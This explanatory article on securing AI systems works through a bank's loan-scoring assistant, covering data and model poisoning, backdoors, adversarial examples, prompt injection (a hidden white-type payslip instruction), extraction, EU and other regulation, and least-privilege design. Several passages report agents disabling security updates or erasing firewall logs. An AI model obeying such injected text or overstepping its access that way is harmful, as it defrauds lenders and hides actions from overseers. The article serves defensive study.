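# Security engineering for AI systems: logging, data governance, evaluation and conformity with standards

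## What has to be secured in an AI system, and from whom

Security engineering for AI systems means building and running software that contains a trained model so that it keeps working as intended when someone tries to steal from it, tamper with it or misuse it. Its goals come from computer security: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Research on adversarial machine learning describes attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 such papers posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

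For security purposes, an AI system is the model together with its data, prompts, tools and interfaces, and the infrastructure it runs on. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Many current systems are also agents, which use tools to run code, change records or take other actions over several steps.

### An example: a bank's loan assistant

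Suppose a bank in the European Union receives 10,000 loan applications a day, each a web form with uploaded documents, mostly payslips and bank statements. The bank has downloaded an open-weight language model (one whose developer publishes the weights), trained it further on 500,000 past applications and their repayment records, and installed it on its own servers.

For each application, the assistant reads the form and the uploads, searches the bank's lending policy for the rules that apply, and looks up the applicant at a credit bureau. It then writes a score from 0 to 100 and a short justification into the case system, the database of the bank's loan files. Loan officers make the decision and can type questions to the assistant about a case.

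The assistant works through one service account, which can read and change every open case, because that was the quickest way to connect it. It cannot pay out money or edit the lending policy. An officer makes the final decision, but this is a limited safeguard because in practice officers see the score and the justification, and open the documents only when a case is large or borderline. At five minutes a file, reading 10,000 files would take about 833 hours, or the full working day of more than 100 officers.

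| Part of the system | In the bank assistant | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500,000 past applications and repayment records | Read customers' finances; plant records that skew later scores |
| Model weights | The adapted language model, stored as files | Copy the model; swap in an altered one |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on how to score and what to refuse | Learn the scoring rules; rewrite them for every case |
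| Retrieved and uploaded documents | Lending policy, payslips, bank statements | Insert false rules or hidden instructions |
| Tools and credentials | Policy search, credit-bureau lookup, the case-system account | Change cases; pull credit records |
| Logs | Stored inputs, outputs and tool calls | Read personal data; erase traces |
| Ordinary infrastructure | Servers, network, web portal, staff accounts | Reach any of the parts above |

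Logs are easy to leave off such a list, but a log that keeps the full text of every application is a second copy of the bank's most sensitive data. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) published jointly with its British, American and other counterparts, class logs as sensitive. Tools matter because they introduce trust boundaries, the points at which material from one party reaches a component that another party relies on. Dehghantanha (2026) uses these boundaries to map attacks on systems that combine language models with tools and retrieved documents. The loan assistant has such a boundary at every upload.

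### Who attacks

The most likely attacker is an applicant. Applicants don't need to break in, because the bank invites them to send text that the model will read, and they gain directly from a better score. Dishonest brokers have the same access and can send hundreds of applications, which lets them experiment.

Staff start with more access than outsiders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a scenario in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Another scenario starts with a supplier. An attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits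 the agent's broad access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action in them.

Some intruders have no interest in the loans themselves, and they increasingly use AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued guidance in December 2026 on containing such intrusions faster, as AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure became more pervasive.

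Harm can also occur without an attacker. An agent may reach its goal in a way its designers did not want. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling "rogue" agents that three US agencies issued in October. The bank should therefore include the assistant itself in its list of threats.

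### The main attacks

**Data poisoning** means planting data in a training set to change how the model behaves. A fraud ring might take out 200 small loans listing the same fictitious employer, repay them all on time, and wait for the bank to retrain its model. If the model learns to associate that employer with good borrowers, the ring applies for large loans. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses the term only for training data. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard of May 2026 on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, extends it to tampering with documents that the system retrieves while running.

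**Model poisoning** targets the model itself or a ready-made component that goes into it. Someone could have altered the bank's open-weight model before the bank downloaded it, so that a rare phrase in an application always produces a high score while other applications are scored normally. This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor. In a related but cruder attack, the attacker hides program code in the model file, and the code runs when the bank loads the file.

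An **adversarial example** is an input with a small change that produces a very different and unwanted output. NIST cites altered stop signs that image classifiers misclassified as speed-limit signs. On a scanned payslip, a pattern of specks too faint for a clerk to notice might lead the model to read a monthly income of €2,100 as €7,100.

**Prompt injection** is text supplied to a model as data that the model follows as an instruction. For example, an applicant might add a line in white type to the bottom of a payslip, telling any system that reads it to give a score of 95 and describe the income as verified. This is indirect injection, because the instruction arrives inside a document. A loan officer who typed a similar instruction into the question box would be attempting direct injection.

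**Extraction** covers the theft of weights or data. An intruder can copy the weight files, but an outsider can also imitate the model using only its normal outputs. A broker who learns the scores of several thousand slightly varied loan applications can train an imitation of the model and practise on it. Related attacks recover information about the training data from the model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which here would reveal that the person had once applied to the bank for a loan.

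Some attackers want only to stop the service. A "sponge" attack sends inputs designed to use as much computing time as possible. An assistant that has to process 10,000 files a day has little spare capacity to handle them.

### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

All of this runs on ordinary computers, so an ordinary security failure is enough to lose it. An attacker who finds the weight files on an unprotected server needs no knowledge of machine learning to steal them. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers only AI-specific weaknesses and leaves conventional security requirements in force. Those requirements have become more pressing. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from November 2026, deals with attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks" and, as its title indicates, mostly exploit old weaknesses. The same month, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that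 years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations open to AI that uncovers longstanding flaws.

Conventional security methods do not extend to the model's behaviour, because nobody wrote it. A reviewer can check the code that calculates interest on a loan against the contract, but cannot find a line in a model's weights that sets how far a recent change of job lowers a credit score. Training data plays the role that source code plays in other software, so anyone who can change the data can, to some extent, change the program.

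Instructions and data also share one channel in a language model. An older flaw, SQL injection, arises when a careless program pastes text from a web form into a database command. If the form asks for a surname, a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command. The quotation mark ends the data, so the database reads what follows as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the system prompt, the lending policy and the payslip as one run of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token.

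*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC essay by David C from December 2025, concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. They can reduce the risk by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by marking untrusted passages. Filters that block known phrases help less, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The essay prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges gets a program with high privileges to act for them. Here, the applicant cannot write to the case system but can exploit the assistant's ability to do so. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but the essay calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

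That argument is about how current models work, and it might not apply to a different design. But NIST points out that the machine-learning algorithms now in wide use lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Most defences are used because they seem to work against the attacks people have tried. Even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would let one through every day if 100 of the bank's 10,000 daily applications carried a hidden instruction, and the applicants who failed could reword and reapply.

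AI systems are also harder to repair. When a conventional program has a flaw, a developer rewrites the faulty lines and ships a patch. If the bank discovers that a fictitious employer raises scores, it has no faulty line to rewrite. It can retrain the model without the planted records, add a rule to the system prompt or put a filter in front of the model, but any of these may change honest applicants' scores. The 2023 guidelines therefore advise developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it accordingly.

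How much of this risk is tolerable depends on the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and David C suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The loan assistant handles sensitive data and its account can rewrite any open case, so as it stands it does not meet the agencies' advice. The bank has to either restrict what the assistant can do or stop using it.

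### Secure by design

Secure by design is the principle that a manufacturer builds protection into a product from the start, so that customers do not have to add it later. Its best-known official statement, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2023), was backed by nine other agencies and concerned conventional software. The agencies complained that manufacturers shipped flawed products, fixed them later, and left customers to apply the patches at their own expense. They asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of security. A related principle, secure by default, means that the product is safe as delivered. The agencies compared its protections to seatbelts, which are included in the price of every new car. CISA's *Secure by Design* page lists logging among the features that should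 be included at no extra charge.

The extension to AI followed within months. According to the NCSC, its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, warned about the perils of retrofitting security into AI systems in a speech at Chatham House in June 2023. That November, the NCSC, CISA and partner agencies, from 18 countries in all, published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines keep the April principles and apply them to four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They also include an earlier step, in which the developer considers whether AI is the right tool for the task.

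The April document rested partly on the observation that a few root causes produce a large share of software flaws, so a manufacturer can remove whole classes of flaws at once, for example by using parameterised queries throughout. This reasoning applies less well to AI systems because prompt injection has no equivalent remedy so far. Secure by design for an AI system therefore has to rely more on limiting the damage that a manipulated model can do.

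### Who is responsible

ETSI divides the work among several roles. The developer creates or adapts the model or system. The operator builds it into its own infrastructure and keeps it running. The data custodian controls who may use the data and answers for its integrity. End-users are the employees or consumers who work with the result. Developer and operator correspond roughly to "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, though an operator that changes the system can also become a provider. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, for everyone in the chain from provider to distributor.

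One organisation can hold several roles. The bank adapted the model and runs it, so it is both developer and operator, as well as custodian of the 500,000 past applications. The company that released the original weights is also a developer, and the loan officers are end-users. Applicants are harder to place. They do not use the assistant, and ETSI's remaining category, "affected entities", is worded to cover people who are *not* directly affected by the system's decisions, although an applicant whom the assistant scores wrongly is directly affected. ETSI's wording may be a drafting slip.

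The 2023 guidelines make the developers of AI components mainly responsible for security, because those who build on someone else's model can seldom see enough of it to judge the risk. A developer that cannot remove a risk should tell downstream users what the risk is and how to use the component safely. For the loan assistant, this duty falls first on the company that released the weights and then on the bank's development team, which should warn the loan officers plainly that a payslip can contain instructions to the assistant.

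## Finding out which laws and standards apply

In ETSI's terms, the bank is both developer and operator of its loan assistant, but its legal duties depend on where people use the system, what they use it for, what role the bank has in law, and what its customers demand. It makes sense to take these in order, because one answer can rule out a whole law before anyone has to read it closely.

The documents a team finds will differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can enforce it. A standard is a technical specification that an organisation has to follow only if a law or contract requires it, or if the organisation claims to conform. Guidance is advisory. Harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to give technical detail to a law, are voluntary. But once the EU's Official Journal cites one, authorities presume that a product which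 follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are drafting their cybersecurity standard for this purpose.

### Place, use, role and customers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also applies to organisations based outside the EU. It covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, any organisation there that uses one, and anyone elsewhere whose system produces output for use in the EU. A bank in Singapore that scores applicants for its Dublin branch is therefore covered. The Act dates from 2024, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidation, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the wording after the July 2026 changes.

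How strict the Act is depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation automatically. The bank's assistant gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, which is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, so it is high-risk even though a loan officer makes the decision. A separate tool that only looked for forged payslips would probably not be high-risk, since the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

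The Act's main roles are the provider, who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Putting into service includes supply "for own use", so a bank that builds an assistant for its own loan officers is a provider as well as a deployer. A bank that buys a finished scoring product is only a deployer. But a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loans becomes a provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one.

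By choosing an open-weight model, the bank may get less information than a paying customer would, while having the same obligations to the authorities. The Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but it exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they are in the class with "systemic risk". Article 25 does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it, even if the model is openly licensed. It is hard to see how this would work when the bank has only downloaded the model and has no dealings with its supplier.

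Customers' requirements matter most to companies that sell. A buyer can demand more than the law does, and voluntary standards often become binding through such demands. Under ETSI's standard, an organisation that works with an external provider should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. The loan assistant has no outside customers, but the bank is a customer of its own suppliers and can write such requirements into its contracts with them.

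### What the AI Act requires

Article 10 governs the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider's data management has to cover the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These rules mostly concern quality and fairness, but the bank would also need a record of the data's origin to trace 200 planted loans. If the bank needs especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, the amended Act allows it to use that data only under strict conditions, including access controls and deletion afterwards.

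Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, notice substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use. For credit scoring it gives only the purposes, so the bank must work out which events to record. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under both articles, financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, though a cautious bank would still treat six months as a minimum.

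Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't set a test or pass mark, and it doesn't name prompt injection. The bank should still assume that Article 15 covers prompt injection, because hidden text on a payslip fits the Act's description of "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and anyone who raises their score with such text has altered the system's output.

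As a deployer, the bank also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions for use (here its own), monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision about them. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Loan officers who usually see only a score and a justification may be unable to provide much oversight, whatever their training. Article 27 also requires anyone using AI for credit scoring to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use.

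Article 55 is about something else, the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its provider must test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The bank's own training is nowhere near this scale. Suppose its model has 30 billion parameters and the 500,000 past applications average 3,000 tokens each, or 1.5 billion tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over the data takes

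6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

about 37,000 times less than the threshold. If Article 55 matters here at all, it binds the company that trained the original model.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay in its recitals to late standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

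Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, as originally scheduled. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act also has a grace rule for older systems, which could matter more to the bank than the new date. If a high-risk system is already in service when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The loan assistant is already running, so on paper the bank could avoid the duties in Articles 10 to 15 by leaving it unchanged. Relying on this looks unwise because the Act does not define a significant change in design, and retraining the model or replacing the base model may well count as one. Avoiding changes would also prevent the bank from repairing the system properly. The grace rule does not affect other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the 500,000 past applications,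 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU banks since January 2025, requires them to manage the risks of all their information technology, including AI.

### Where the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements" (hardware and software) on the EU market. *CRA and EU AI Act*, a summary by the testing company Nemko Digital, describes the two parts of the Cyber Resilience Act's main annex. Part I covers the product itself, including secure default settings, logging and protection of data. Part II covers the maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities and delivering updates.

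A software company that sells a loan-scoring program to banks would fall under both Acts, but Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares it from proving cybersecurity compliance twice. According to Prighter's *Chapter 1*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, the program counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of the AI Act's Article 15 if the product satisfies Part I, the maker's processes satisfy Part II, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the last condition, a vendor with good passwords and prompt patches still has to deal with attacks on the model. A recital reproduced by Springlex likewise calls for a risk assessment that takes the AI system's own resilience into account. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that accuracy and robustness remain under Article 15. The Omnibus copied the rule into the AI Act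 to make it easier to find, without changing it.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Sorena's unofficial guide, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. That is nine days after the AI Act's new date for credit scoring. The Cyber Resilience Act as adopted requires manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents earlier, from 11 September 2026.

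The bank is probably outside this law, which covers only products supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The recitals expressly exclude software that a public body develops solely for its own use. They contain no equivalent exclusion for private companies, but a program that never leaves the bank is not on the market either. The bank's position could change if it put its application form into a mobile app. The app would probably be a product, and the Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to perform its functions. Depending on how the bank built the app, that might include the assistant behind it.

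### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 gives engineers more practical guidance than either Act. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is voluntary, and following it does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It is not designed for academics whose systems will never go into use.

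The standard arranges 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
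| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle has numbered provisions. "Shall" in a provision marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it may decline. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotations. The choice of verb does not affect a provision's legal force, since even a "shall" binds only an organisation that has chosen the standard or accepted it in a contract.

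Under Principle 12, for example, operators *shall* log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities, but they *should* analyse those logs to detect anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour. The bank could therefore record all 10,000 applications a day, never look at the records, and still conform on this point. The log would show 200 borrowers with the same fictitious employer, but nobody would notice until the large loans failed. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release and deployers to monitor them in use. A bank that follows ETSI's standard to prepare for the Act should treat log analysis as compulsory.

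Other provisions require developers and operators to grant a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. The assistant's account, which can change every open case, fails this requirement. Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the bank cannot rely on the test results that came with the download. Using independent security testers is recommended but not required.

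### The United States, Britain and China

American federal policy has relied more on advice. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding duties with voluntary documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's security publications are also voluntary for private companies, unless a contract requires them. Three of them adapt NIST's general security documents to AI, of which one is final and two are unfinished.

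SP 800-218A, which NIST finalized in July 2024, extends the agency's general framework for secure software development to generative AI and large foundation models. It recommends, among other things, that developers confirm the integrity of training, testing and fine-tuning data before using them.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), also known as IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST issued the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In March 2026 its publication page listed no later version. Anyone who plans to cite the profile in a contract should check for a newer version first.

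The third project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has not yet produced an overlay to comply with. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. The project was called *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so a search may turn up the project as both COSAiS and COSIS. It plans overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The loan assistant could fall under the first three, since it is an adapted language model that predicts repayment and uses tools. At the start of December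 2026, the project page had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026.

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. ETSI built its standard on this code, so both have 13 principles, and the standard's list of roles still refers to "the voluntary Code". An organisation that meets the ETSI standard will already follow most of the British code.

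China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, and services capable of influencing public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A national standard on the security of such services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company preparing for an official assessment has good reason to follow it. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese bank with an identical assistant for its own loan officers would probably fall outside them. The bank would still be subject to China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. In the EU, the same system is high-risk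 because of its effect on applicants, even though they never use it.

### AI used for security work

Annex III of the AI Act has no entry for security work as such. An agent that runs penetration tests, or a model that sorts security alerts, is not high-risk merely because it could do damage. Some of these tools fall outside the Act, though the exclusions are narrower than they may seem.

The Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the user is. If a company sells the same vulnerability finder to a defence ministry and to the bank, the Act may not cover the ministry's use, but it does cover the bank's. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A third exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches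 the market, which helps a laboratory that measures a new model's hacking ability on its own machines. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out its prototype on a client's live network should not count on it.

AI "safety components" are high-risk in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, so the classification of a security tool used there depends on whether it is a safety component. Under Recital 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take the same position and, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, distinguish clearly between safety and cybersecurity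 components.

That settles the matter for a tool that only monitors and sends alerts, but the answer is less certain for an agent that can act. Suppose a water company lets a defensive agent disconnect pump controllers during an attack, and the agent disconnects them by mistake. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A recital helps interpret an article but cannot override it, so the company would be unwise to rely on recital 55 alone.

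A security tool can also be high-risk for an unrelated reason. If the bank used AI to watch its staff for signs of fraud or data theft, the system might fall under the entry for monitoring and evaluating the behaviour of workers. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to commercial security software as it does to other products, and it requires stricter assessment for some kinds, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems.

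### The bank's list

The procedure gives the duties below for the loan assistant. The dates for Articles 10 to 27 hold if the bank does not rely on the grace rule.

| Duty | Source | Legal force for the bank | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks from information technology | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Law | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Protect applicants' personal data | GDPR | Law | Since 25 May 2018 |
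| Govern training, validation and test data | AI Act, Article 10 | Law, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Build in automatic event recording | AI Act, Article 12 | Law, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs with the bank's financial records | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Law, as provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Resist poisoning, manipulated inputs and theft of data | AI Act, Article 15 | Law, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
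| Oversee and monitor the system; inform applicants | AI Act, Article 26 | Law, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | AI Act, Article 27 | Law, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Test and protect the original model | AI Act, Article 55 | None; binds the model's developer if the model has systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Meet product security requirements | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably none while the assistant stays in-house | 11 December 2027; reporting from 11 September 2026 |
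| Limit permissions; log actions; re-evaluate the downloaded model | ETSI, "shall" | Voluntary; required for a claim of conformity | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| Analyse the logs; use independent testers | ETSI, "should" | Recommended | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| Check the integrity of data before training | SP 800-218A | Guidance | Final, July 2024 |
| Apply the Cyber AI Profile | IR 8596 | None; preliminary draft | 16 December 2025 |
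| Apply the SP 800-53 overlays | COSIS project | None; no overlay listed | Outline of January 2026 |

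## Modelling threats and limiting what the system can do

A threat model is a written account of how someone could attack or misuse a system and what its owner will do about it. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to make one, and to revisit it whenever they add or change a setting, but lets them choose the method. The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, sets out the order in which to do the work. Its publication is planned for January 2027, so details may still change.

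### From circumstances to measures

The CEN-CENELEC draft begins with what the system is for, who can reach it, how it runs, and which assets need protection. It then covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the system, followed by threats, which are the ways someone could exploit those weaknesses. This order helps with AI because some weaknesses, such as the mixing of instructions with data, exist whether or not anyone has exploited them yet. The draft then defines risk as a combination of the probability of an incident and the size of the loss.

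Measures come last and are of five kinds: those that prevent an attack, detect it, respond while it is under way, resolve it by removing the cause, and "control" it by limiting the consequences over time. The draft has headings for all five under data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It covers threats to generative models in one short clause without these headings, so the bank must work out its own five entries for prompt injection.

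| Step | Bank's entry for hidden instructions in an upload |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Anyone can apply online; officers usually read only the score and justification |
| Assets | Scores, case records, credit reports, the service account |
| Vulnerabilities | The model reads policy and payslip as one text; its account can change every open case |
| Threat | An applicant or broker hides an instruction in white type |
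| Risk | One success a day; about €1.2 million a year in bad loans, and more if one injection alters many cases |
| Prevent | Discard text that a person could not see; let an isolated model extract a few fixed fields |
| Detect | Flag hidden text, refused writes, and incomes that do not match the bank statement |
| Respond | Hold the application; suspend the assistant's write access |
| Resolve | Close the route; restore altered records; rescore affected applications |
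| Control | Let the assistant write only a draft, and only in the case at hand |

As before, the loss estimate assumes 100 hidden instructions a day, of which one succeeds. It also assumes that each success leads the bank to grant a €10,000 loan it would otherwise have refused. If a third of those loans are never repaid, the yearly loss is 365 × €10,000 × ⅓, or about €1.2 million. Every input is a guess, and the guess about how many instructions succeed matters most.

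Published threat lists do not help much in estimating how likely an attack is. MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues techniques against AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, and David C notes that prompt injection is at the top. ETSI refers its readers to material from both organisations. But neither list is based on measured frequencies. OWASP's order reflects expert judgement. ATLAS is more a catalogue than a ranking, and it includes techniques seen only in demonstrations alongside ones that criminals have used. A team that assumes the highest-listed attacks are the most likely may spend its budget defending against the wrong ones.

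Defenders of the lists can reply that nobody has good figures for how often each attack occurs. Victims seldom publish attacks, a successful injection may leave nothing unusual behind, and attackers change methods once a defence becomes common, so last year's counts could mislead too. This seems a fair defence of using the lists to check that nothing has been forgotten, but it doesn't justify using them to set priorities. For at least one attack, the bank can easily get its own figure by counting how many of a month's uploads contain text in white or microscopic type.

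### Why limiting the consequences comes first

David C advises assuming that whoever controls the text can use every tool the model can call, so the worst case is the same as giving an attacker those tools directly. The main safeguards should therefore be deterministic, meaning that ordinary code enforces the same limit whatever the model produces.

Results from the newest models make this look pessimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs in which planted instructions succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models without additional safeguards. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found no successes in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. They caution that this may reflect the attacks in their benchmark and that stronger, adaptive attacks could still work. If 100 applications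 a day carried a planted instruction, the bank would still see about 33 successful attacks a year at a rate of 0.09%.

The bank's own model is probably much more vulnerable to attack. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models and found that attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time when the models had no defence. On Qwen3-32B, the closest in size to a 30-billion-parameter loan model, 278 of 929 attacks succeeded, or 30%. Only 63 succeeded on the smallest Qwen3 model, presumably because it was worse at following instructions, including an attacker's. At a 30% success rate, the bank's estimated loss rises from €1.2 million a year to about €36 million.

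### Permissions and identities

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent should never have more access than the person using it. David C cites a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read an applicant's payslip should have no power over anyone else's case, because the applicant can only submit an application.

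To apply this, the bank has to replace its single service account with separate identities and permissions for the policy search, the credit lookup and the case writer. For every application, the case system issues a credential that opens only that case and expires when the work is done. The credit lookup takes the applicant's name from the form, so the model cannot request a report on somebody else. When an officer types a question, the assistant acts with that officer's rights. The same arrangement would have stopped the insider who got a software-update agent to clean up the firewall logs, because the insider had no rights over them.

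ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as image reading in a model used only for text. The assistant needs image reading for scanned payslips, but the officers' question box doesn't. Restrictions like these have to be maintained. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

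### The same injection against two assistants

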